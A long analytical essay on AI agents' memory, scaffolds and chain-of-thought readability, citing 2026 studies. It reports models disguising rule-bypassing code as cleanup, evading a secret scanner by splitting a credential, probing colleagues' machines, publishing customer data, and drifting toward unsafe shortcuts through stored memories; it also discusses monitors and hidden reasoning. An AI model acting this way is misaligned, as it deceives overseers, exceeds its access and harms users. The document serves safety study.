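Much reasoning has moved inside the model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 sets of problems, requiring it to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). The researchers estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Both figures are uncertain. Astra did so well on many of the tests that the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of very long problems and assume it would fail them all, and the range for GPT-5.5 extends to about an hour.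 The change is clearer in the raw scores. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its scores averaged 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37.

A participant in the 2023 discussion later argued that models of the usual design could not reliably combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. In a related test, Astra followed chains of ten lookups without a mistake. Its score on competition mathematics problems rose by about 12 points when the researchers added a count from 1 to 500 after each question. The added text let the model do more computation but showed readers nothing about its reasoning.

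Written reasoning still helps on harder problems, as Christiano predicted. Astra solved 55% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test without it, while OpenAI reports 95% with it. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, the figures are 92% without it and 98.5% with it. The test conditions differed, so the gaps are approximate.

The reasoning Astra writes down is also less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought were shorter than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, more often empty, and less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. In coding tasks that were impossible without breaking a rule, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same trick as ordinary code cleanup. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning, and this control increased during reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra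 could hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and the gap with Sol mostly disappeared when Astra wrote at length.

Some of the alarm about Astra concerned its architecture. A model can think only so far in one step of computation, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). Astra reportedly runs the same layers of its network several times, a design called "recurrent depth" that could let it think further before it writes anything (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

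Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was less impressed. He compared the technique to making a model deeper, citing a small model that runs 22 layers twice and so behaves like one with 44. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises a more lasting worry, that competition could push companies to increase the number of loops. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down, which companies could publish. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report on how readable their models' reasoning is. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and OpenAI is confident that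 the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. If both are right, ordinary training may keep making reasoning less readable even if companies give up loops.

These results weaken the case for external planning more than the case for external memory. A comparison of three removal quotes might fit within thirty minutes of unwritten work, so the manager's file may contain the choice and a plausible reason, but not the real reason. A month's project is far longer, and without native state the assistant has to write down anything it will need the next week.

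However, a hidden plan might not need a written record. A model that reaches the same conclusion whenever it sees the same facts can reach it again each time it reads the file, even if the file contains only those facts. People also can no longer assume that the model doesn't know it is part of an agent, because developers train models for that role. In tests before Astra's release, Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being under evaluation in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting.

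### Who reads the notes

If the assistant writes 2,000 words of notes a day, the manager's file will be 40,000 words by day 20. She bought the assistant to save time and is unlikely to read all of it. Another model can check the notes, as Cotton-Barratt proposed and as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also proposed, but somebody has to set that up and act on what it finds. If the file goes unread, it protects her no better than native state would.

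A third-party memory layer also splits the evidence between its operator and the model's developer. The operator can search every stored note but cannot read the model's encrypted reasoning. The developer can read the reasoning and the few notes that the scaffold puts into each call, but not the rest of the store. If one note in a thousand contains an instruction to ignore the landlord in later sessions, the developer may see it only when the scaffold retrieves it. Some of OpenAI's business customers can also arrange for the company to retain none of their data, which makes it harder to connect calls from different days. The researchers who argued in 2023 that memory and planning are safer outside the model mostly wrote as if one overseer could see the whole agent.

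The developer can still watch what the agent does. OpenAI automatically monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. In its tests, a monitor that saw only inputs, actions and outputs did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol, although in one case only because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. Scaffold operators also have a record of inputs, actions and outputs, since their software carries out the actions. Such a record is good evidence of a destructive act, but OpenAI warns that it is often not enough to distinguish deliberate poor work from an honest mistake.

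### Astra's shorthand

Notes can also become hard to read when nobody is trying to hide anything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. In one version of the test, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it invented a compact notation for them. One note from a game labelled s5i5 begins:

`L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…`

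According to ARC Prize, this note records the level, a local rotation index and the lengths of some mechanisms. L8 is therefore the level, and q2 is presumably the rotation. Other notes from the same game identify mechanisms by colour number, so "14=1" probably means that the mechanism of colour 14 has length 1. ARC Prize doesn't explain the hub or the arrow, but they may mean that the part with colour 8 points down from a central pivot.

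A person who knew the game could learn this notation quickly, as chess players learn theirs. It suits a game of positions and lengths, and ARC Prize admired its precision. In another game, Astra recorded the turn, its position, its empty hands and the direction it faced in nearly plain English. These notes are compressed, but they don't look meant to conceal anything.

The office assistant's notes might be harder to audit. ARC Prize could compare each note with a recording of a simple game whose rules it knew, but nobody has a complete recording of an office move. In the assistant's notes, "L8" might mean the lease's eighth clause on Monday and the eighth lorry a week later. The pressure to abbreviate will probably persist, because shorter notes cost less to send and leave more of the context window free. Cotton-Barratt foresaw that the parts of an agent might develop more efficient ways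 to communicate, and suggested using translation tools or deliberately keeping the text readable even if the agent works a little less well.

An operator could check whether the notes are a usable record by asking a different model, or a human colleague, to continue the job from them. If the substitute can't, the notes are missing something important or express it in a way that only the first model can interpret. This check would not catch a plan that the model works out afresh each day.

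Ordinary code is easier to check than shorthand. When ARC Prize let Astra write programs while it played, Astra built separate tools for finding a path through a maze, handling combat, predicting the movements of patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened. An auditor can run such a program on a new maze and see whether it works, without trusting the model's account of its own thinking. This is the best recent example of planning outside the model that people can test, though an office move has fewer problems that a short program can solve.

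Commercial pressure may still favour memory that nobody outside the developer can read. In the same games, Astra scored far higher when OpenAI's service kept its native state between calls than when it relied on its own visible notes.

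## How much of a withheld capability scaffolds bring back

The ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra played come closest to a controlled test of how much of a withheld capability outside software can restore. OpenAI, ARC Prize and several other teams have run the same models on these games with different kinds of memory. ARC Prize limited memory to make models easier to compare, not for safety, so the scores measure only usefulness.

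### Games without instructions

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. Each shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out what the objects do and then get through at least six levels. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

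ARC Prize, a nonprofit, had ten members of the public try each game. For every level, it ranks the people who finished by how many moves they took and uses the one in the middle as the human baseline. The AI's score on that level is:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the last is worth six times as much as the first. ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times as many moves as the person on a level, since finishing after that would score less than 4%.

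Forgetting lowers a player's score under this formula. A player that repeats an experiment because it no longer has the result uses extra moves, which count against it even if it wins. The squaring also makes differences in the number of moves look larger than they are. If two systems finish the same levels and one scores three times as high, the lower-scoring system needed only about 1.7 times as many moves.

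### What the official setup left out

When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried each model's visible reply forward to the next turn. It argued that a truly general AI would not need a scaffold built for the task. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

OpenAI was puzzled by its models' low scores and looked at how the setup handled their history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages. A board takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see no more than about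 42 boards at a time.

OpenAI then ran the public games with native state, so the model kept its earlier reasoning and a compressed version of the older moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's tests scored 48%.

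OpenAI had a stake in this finding because it sells the service that made the difference and had a disappointing score to explain. But ARC Prize has since adopted native state as a second official test condition, and its results are consistent with OpenAI's.

ARC Prize's original setup is a simple third-party scaffold, because it stores the model's replies and puts them back into the input. The exact share it recovered is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a score for Sol with neither kind of memory. That score can't be below zero, so the scaffold restored at most 13.3/38.3, or 35%, of what native state provides. If Sol would have scored 5% with no memory, the share would be 25%.

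### Astra with notes and with native state

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 unpublished games, so nobody could have tuned a scaffold to them. Astra played them with only its own notes and, separately, with native state.

The best-known scores are 62.7% with notes and 99.9% with native state, but Astra achieved them at different reasoning settings. The table compares scores achieved at the same setting. Its last column divides the score with notes by the score with native state. The result is the largest share the notes could have restored, since it assumes Astra would have scored zero without them.

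| Reasoning setting | Own notes | Native state | Upper limit on recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 64% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 55% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 39% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 18% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 36% |

The reasoning setting hardly mattered with native state but mattered a great deal with notes, presumably because a model that thinks longer writes better notes and can work out again what it has lost. Oddly, Astra did worse at the low setting than with reasoning switched off, possibly because with reasoning off it did its thinking in the visible reply, which ARC Prize's setup kept, while at the low setting it thought privately and lost the result. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the difference may also be chance.

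The runs with notes also cost more. At the highest setting, ARC Prize paid $26,098 with notes and $17,332 with native state. At the medium setting, it paid $48,090 and $19,285. A customer who had to rely on notes would therefore pay 1.5 to 2.5 times as much for a lower score.

A skilled outsider would give Astra more than notes, though. ARC Prize deliberately kept its setup minimal, so Astra had no searchable archive of the game and could not run code.

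### A complete log, searched with code

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a very simple scaffold with both. The scaffold adds every move, the model's short plan and the resulting board to one text file, and never summarises or deletes anything. Before each batch of moves, the model searches the file with ordinary programming tools. For example, it can find every moment when the score changed, or write a program that replays all the past moves to check whether its theory of the game predicts the recorded boards. The instructions to the model are about 30 lines long.

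This design avoids the problem the office assistant's memory layer had on Monday, when it shortened the landlord's message and lost the instruction about the movers. Nobody has to decide in advance what will matter later. But the file is very long, sometimes more than 320,000 lines.

Fox and colleagues compared this scaffold with the same coding agent without the log, using the same models, tools and limit of 500 moves per game. The agent without the log already had a context window of about 250,000 tokens and could save its own notes and programs. Adding the log raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2%, averaged over five runs. Of the published comparisons on these games, this one best isolates the effect of memory. Changing only how the agent without the log received the current board raised its score by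 3 points, so presentation explains little of the gap.

The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show what is going on. In one, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan several paths so that the ghosts hold switches open at the right moments. In another, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the maze game in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In games where the board showed nearly everything, it did well with or without the log.

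The log was of little use without a good way to search it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it had the full log but could only read files, slightly less than it scored with no log and a full set of tools. Adding keyword search raised the score to 27.2%, and letting the model run Python raised it to 38.3%. Tools for writing and editing files added the last 2.9 points.

Two of the experiments match conditions closely enough to calculate a recovered share. In one, the researchers deleted the agent's own files after every call. Without the log, this lowered GPT-5.5's score by 4.1 points, from 24.0% to 19.9%. With the log, the score fell by only half a point, from 41.2% to 40.7%, so the log made up for about 88% of the damage. If the baseline is instead the original agent, which had its own files but no log, the log restored about five times what the deletion took away, because a complete record was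 much better than the agent's own notes. Each of these scores could be off by 2 to 4 points, so the 88% is very rough.

The other experiment shrank the context window. When the researchers cut it from a million tokens to 100,000 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the score fell by more than 5 points without the log and changed by no more than 0.3 with it. The log therefore recovered at least 94% of the loss, though each setting was run only once. GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern, scoring 44.3% with the log and about a quarter of its usual window, slightly more than with the full window.

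Fox and colleagues also tested persistence between sessions with NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. An agent played the same randomly generated dungeon five times, and the scaffold kept the log from one attempt to the next. Each score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would win the game. On the first attempt, the log made only a modest difference. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while Kimi's averaged 11.3% and 5.1%, a 2.2-fold difference. Several agents that died early in their first attempts did well later, as one would hope with a system that has memory.

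ARC Prize also used PRO-LONG when it let Astra write its own maze solver and other tools, but it did not report a score in its account. A score on the unpublished games would show how much an outsider can close the 36-point gap between scores with notes and scores with native state at the highest reasoning setting.

### From launch day to a perfect score

Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the company's scaffold, running Opus 4.6, scored 36.08% on the public games on 25 March, the day the benchmark launched. The run cost $1,005. In the official setup, the same model had scored about 0.25% at a cost of $8,900.

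The Duke University team behind PRO-LONG was even earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* dates the team's first log-searching agent, which scored 50.2%, to twelve days before the launch. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. The results were erratic. With the Duke scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

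By 15 July, sixteen weeks after the launch, the leaderboard had an entry at 99.0%, and two weeks later it had one at 100%. The builders report these scores themselves, on public games that anyone can study. ARC Prize showed that such a score can mean little by releasing a scaffold that gets 100% by replaying human moves. Fox and colleagues report that the scaffold behind the 99.0% entry scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 moves, so much of the rise probably came from newer models or looser limits rather than better scaffolds.

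Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The model ran in an open-source scaffold made with a general-purpose toolkit and built on PRO-LONG's log. The published code creates a new agent for each batch of moves, so the model keeps nothing from earlier batches except what is in the files. This is good evidence that a strong model can get through a long game using text files instead of native state.

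The 70-point difference can't be attributed to memory alone. Strands also let Opus 5 run shell commands and Python, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The leaderboard run had no code tools and a strict limit on moves. It also used the private games, and ARC Prize has taken conflicting positions on whether those are harder than the public ones. It called the private games significantly harder in its April report, but it treats the public games as harder in its current testing policy.

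NVIDIA scored 100% on the public games by running Opus 5 in its agent system, AVO, which has persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. The company warned against crediting AVO with the difference from the leaderboard score, and acknowledged that its experiment did not isolate the effect of memory.

The older Opus 4.6 scored about 0.25% on the public games in the official setup and 42.4% with PRO-LONG. Across the models tested, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points. If its effect on Opus 4.6 was in that range, the same coding agent without a log would have scored roughly 21% to 27%, and at least half of the improvement would have come from things other than the log, mainly the ability to write and run code.

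Not every combination of memory and code tools works. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, the popular open-source assistant, to play the public games with both. It scored 5.2% and cost $2,912.

### Polishing a scaffold that already works

On other kinds of work, well-known scaffolds can be no better than simple ones. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published such a result in February 2026. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses two general scaffolds: the simple ReAct loop and Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals before any action is taken. Sceptics had suggested that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have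 put far more effort into.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier ones from the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. To check whether chance could explain the differences, it used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random samples drawn from the existing results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

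Some of the failures came from running Codex and Claude Code unsupervised. People usually check on these tools as they work, but nobody did in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex would finish a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

METR's result is compatible with the large gains from PRO-LONG. All four scaffolds METR compared already ran the model in a loop with tools, so the test measured what refining the scaffold adds to a working agent. It provides little evidence of what users lose when a model has no loop or tools.

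Even among working agents, the choice of scaffold sometimes affects accuracy a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between its best and worst scaffold, while GPT-5.5's varied by 6. The 28-point gap is on the high side because it leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures halves it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

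Price can vary much more than accuracy between scaffolds. In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from a public leaderboard that records both. They compared one general-purpose scaffold with others, most of them specialised for a particular test. In the most extreme cases, switching to a specialised scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They put the normal fall in AI prices at about tenfold a year, so such a switch was worth roughly two years of price declines.

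The effect of a specialist scaffold depended on the model. On one set of scientific programming tasks, the specialist scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the same questions Starace used, another specialist scaffold improved some models and made others less accurate, more expensive or both. Gundlach and colleagues caution that these results are relative to the one general scaffold they used as a baseline, and that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their tests. Someone who buys a scaffold because it worked well with last year's model could therefore get worse results with a new model than they would without it.

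They also noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on a test of reproducing scientific results. They suggest as a possible explanation that Anthropic, unlike outsiders, can train its models inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit them. METR's coin-toss result for Opus 4.5 is evidence against a large general advantage. If developers start to gain from training models and scaffolds together, third-party substitutes will fall further behind.

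### Memory of conversations

Conversations are messier than games, which leave a perfect record where each position follows from the one before. In conversation, people correct themselves, change their plans and mention things once in passing. The comparison of twelve memory systems by Zhou and colleagues is the broadest test of how well external memory handles this. It also included two simple baselines. One puts the whole history into the model's input, and the other searches the history for similar passages, as a document retrieval system would.

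The table shows results for some of the systems on two groups of questions about long series of conversations. The first group is about facts that changed, such as the landlord's handover date, and the second is about when things happened and in what order. Each figure is the percentage of answers that contained the expected words.

| System | Changed facts | Timing and order |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 44.4% | 13.3% |
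| Cognee | 37.8% | 18.7% |
| MemoryOS | 35.6% | 16.0% |
| MemOS | 28.9% | 12.0% |
| Whole history in the input | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Simple similarity search | 20.0% | 10.7% |
| Letta (MemGPT) | 17.8% | 12.0% |
| Mem0 | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| SimpleMem | 6.7% | 8.0% |

On changed facts, the best memory layer scored more than twice as high as sending the model everything, while some popular products did worse than having no memory layer. No system did well on timing. The scoring is somewhat harsh because a correct answer in different words doesn't count. When a language model judged a broader set of answers by their meaning, Zep scored highest, at 48.0%. We can't calculate what share of the withheld capability these systems restored, because the comparison didn't include memory built by a model's developer.

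Simple methods did worse as the relevant remark moved further back in the conversation. The score for similarity search fell from 37.1 to 7.4, while systems that linked related facts or summarised each session declined much less. Putting the whole history into the input worked well for short texts, with 42.6% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 19.0% for medium-length ones. It was, however, the most accurate method on a set of database tasks in which each command depended on the ones before. Systems that organised their memories elaborately took far longer to build and search them, often without being much more accurate.

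MemOS came first on a separate test of dates and timing, but that result deserves some caution because the maker of MemOS employs two of the researchers.

Newer models may make memory layers less necessary, at least for histories that fit in the context window. This comparison included GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Finding an old remark is easier than recognizing that a later remark replaced it, but a model that reliably finds both may be able to compare their dates.

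### What comes back cheaply

A record of what happened is the easiest thing to restore. A third party needs only a text file, a loop that keeps calling the model, and tools for searching the file with code. The office assistant's emails, bookings and chats with the manager already pass through the scaffold as text, so the firm could log them in full. When the manager asked about the 18th, the assistant could then search the log for every message from the landlord and read his exact words. This would probably be more reliable than a memory layer that keeps only a one-line summary, though nobody seems to have tested it on a real office move.

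Unlike a game's log, the assistant's log would be incomplete. If the landlord tells the manager in the corridor that the lift is out of order, the scaffold has no record of it. Built-in memory would miss it too, so the gap wouldn't count against the substitute. The assistant would also find it harder to check its conclusions. A model that has misunderstood a game can replay the log and see that its prediction was wrong, but no program can rerun last week to test whether another removal company would have been better.

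Keeping the record current takes more work, because somebody has to build the links between facts or the rules for retiring old ones. The wide gap between Zep and Mem0 shows that a buyer can easily choose badly. Questions about timing remain hard for every memory layer Zhou and colleagues tested.

Unwritten reasoning is the hardest thing for an outsider to restore. The model can often work out its conclusions again from a complete record, and Opus 5 did so well enough to finish every public game, but the customer has to pay for the repeated reasoning. The model is least likely to recover a conclusion that depended on a judgement the record doesn't explain, such as the assistant's decision to trust one removal company's estimate more than another's.

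## Whether the danger returns with the capability

A complete log would let the office assistant look up the landlord's exact words on day 20. It would also put the assistant in a state that no safety tester had examined, and its memory was wiped every night mainly to prevent that. Scores on puzzle games don't measure this second effect.

Whether the danger returns depends on what causes it. A notebook can give a model the same sort of text as built-in memory would, but it doesn't change how the developer trained the model.

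### Lessons from harmless work

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing animals. The child may care about animals no more than before, but the new fact changes how the child acts on that care. What an AI learns might likewise change its behaviour, whether it learns which folder a report belongs in or how to hide its actions. Herd expected most lessons to be harmless. But a filter can't simply reject every lesson that changes how the model acts, because only those lessons are worth storing. In 2025 Herd had mostly anecdotal evidence and suggested testing the idea with existing memory systems, which several groups have since done.

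In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an external memory of lessons from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites, and then asked them to do harmful things. The models' weights did not change. In one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without the memory and 50% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%. The rate rose for every model in all three sets of tests.

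Longer inputs alone can change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests, almost the same as with no memory. The content of the lessons had therefore made the agents less safe, and retrieving more lessons at once made them even less safe.

A lesson from a successful task describes how to get something done, but rarely when to stop. If the office assistant has twenty notes about sending suppliers the documents they ask for, it may be more likely to send a fraudster the staff address list. Zhao and colleagues read through cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed most of them to habits of this kind. In simulated household tasks, however, they attributed 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model, to better formatting. The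 memory had helped the agent produce valid commands, so it completed harmful tasks that it would previously have attempted and failed.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports a larger change in a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model. The agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its input, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so less than half of the lost refusals led to successful harm.

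The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, another agent's behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds and then became much worse at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This agent would have passed a 50-round safety test. The researchers used only ten questions at each check, so the exact round is uncertain, but testers would have trouble anticipating a history like this one.

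Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories themselves, each suggesting a tempting shortcut. With these histories in memory, seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without memory, they never did. A bad history can therefore mislead a model that otherwise behaves well, but this test doesn't measure how often real work produces such histories.

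Some scaffolds store programs as well as notes, and the programs can carry a danger from one task to the next. In another test by Shao and colleagues, agents could write a tool during one task and reuse it in a second, where security mattered more. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent skipped a check when using it.

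Third parties can build all of these memories, so the results apply directly to scaffolds. They show that adding outside memory can make a model less safe, but not whether a developer's own memory would have been better or worse.

### Memories that distort answers

If the office manager once mentioned that she struggled at school, the assistant might bring this up months later when she asks about a medicine, or leave out details as too difficult for her. If she also said that the cheapest removal company is always the best choice, the assistant might agree with her when she asks for an objective comparison.

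*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for both problems. Each test put a short list of memories about an imaginary user into the system prompt, then asked a question. When the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, the median model let them affect its answer inappropriately in 53% of cases. When they contained a belief or self-image that the model might flatter, the median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both, at 4% and 59%. Randomly swapping memories between tests of the first kind cut failures by a factor of 2 to 12, which confirmed that the particular memories mattered.

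Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find questions that tended to cause failures, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. Because they tested only chat, the results don't show how an agent with an email account would behave.

This hazard, though, depends little on who stores the memory. A third-party memory layer also puts its facts into the model's input as text, so storing the same facts should produce much the same distortion.

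### Why late correction works less well

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) explains why rewriting the instructions of an assistant that has become careless may not be enough to correct it. The paper divides a persistent agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its description of itself, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. People can easily read and restore the self-description, but it influences what the agent stores, and those memories remain after someone restores the old description.

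Tallam tested this with a small OpenAI model. Another model scored its answers for how strongly they showed a terse, decisive style. With a self-description that stressed caution, the agent scored 2.0. With one that stressed quick and confident action, it scored 7.0. The agent then built up memories under the second description. When Tallam brought back the cautious description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that survived was:

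(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The figure is very rough because it comes from only five test tasks, and it reflects only a partial correction. The model's weights hadn't changed, so deleting the memories as well would have put the agent back exactly where it started. The office manager could do the same, but she would have to notice the problem first.

Milder remedies have only partly helped. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and make its own decisions, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that an agent stayed safer if its memory included times when it had refused harmful tasks, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks.

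Removing one fact is easier, provided the software removes every copy. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues hid invented codes in users' chat histories and then deleted them. When they deleted a code only from the original record, questions to the agent could still recover it from a summary in about 20% of cases, no less often than if they had deleted nothing. When they also rewrote, removed or blanked out the affected summary, questions never recovered the code. A third party can therefore honour a request to forget, but one that deletes only the original record may wrongly believe it has done so.

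Lasting memory also gives outsiders something to tamper with, because a false entry can affect every later session until somebody removes it.

### Long runs without the developer's safeguards

OpenAI trained its long-running model to retain instructions because its models had become worse at this as a run went on. The model then stayed aligned for longer. The effects of that training are in the model's weights, so they would carry over to any scaffold that OpenAI allowed to use the model.

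But a scaffold could bring back the failure that the training fixed, because the model can't follow an instruction that a summary has left out. The training should carry over best to scaffolds that repeat the original instructions word for word in every call.

OpenAI's monitor would carry over less well to an outsider's scaffold. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who decides whether the work should continue. In a scaffold, one run may consist of thousands of calls, some to other companies' models. OpenAI could still inspect and block calls to its own models, but whoever operates the scaffold would have to stop the rest of the run. The operator might also prefer fewer interruptions. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary pauses.

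The new safeguards missed some minor incidents during OpenAI's replays. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to colleagues. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access. However, it had introduced the training and the monitor together, so its experience doesn't show how safe the model would be for an outsider, who would get the training without the monitor.

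An attentive outsider could still catch some of the same behaviour. When the model split up an access credential to get past a scanner, it explained what it was doing in its messages to the user as well as in its private reasoning.

Outsiders can also add persistence that a developer left out. If a model gives up easily, a scaffold can prompt it to keep trying, but the prompt won't give it the skill to find a security flaw.

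### The same model in different scaffolds

The best recent evidence on whether safety carries over comes from running the same model in several scaffolds. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 212 programming tasks, each with a safety trap, such as a malicious program among the files or a request to remove a security check. Each task had a version without the trap, which showed whether the model could do the work at all. Software then checked for actual damage, such as a secret arriving on another server.

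The researchers ran every task four times and counted it as harmful if any run caused damage. They excluded tasks if the model did not complete the harmless counterpart every time. The table gives some of the results. Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode are both open-source scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent is very simple, and OpenCode has more features.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks with harm | Harmless twins completed |
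|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 20.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mini-SWE-agent | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 63.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 56.5% | 94.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | Mini-SWE-agent | 28.4% | 96.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Codex | 77.0% | 96.2% |

A model is not reliably safer in its own developer's scaffold. Opus 4.8 was safest in Anthropic's Claude Code, but GPT-5.6 Sol was least safe in OpenAI's Codex. The largest safety gap between scaffolds was for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was equally competent in Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, but caused harm on nearly three times as many tasks in Codex.

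Part of the explanation may be how hard a scaffold pushes the model to finish. Codex tells the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download a company's support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking, and published the files. In another run, it stopped because it took the same instructions to be about finishing work, not overriding its judgement. The effect must vary between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol's harm rate was only 3 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent.

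Feng and colleagues turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, so people who leave them on should be safer than these figures suggest. The results show that safety can change with the scaffold, but half of the runs took about three minutes or less, so they don't show what happens in jobs that last for days.

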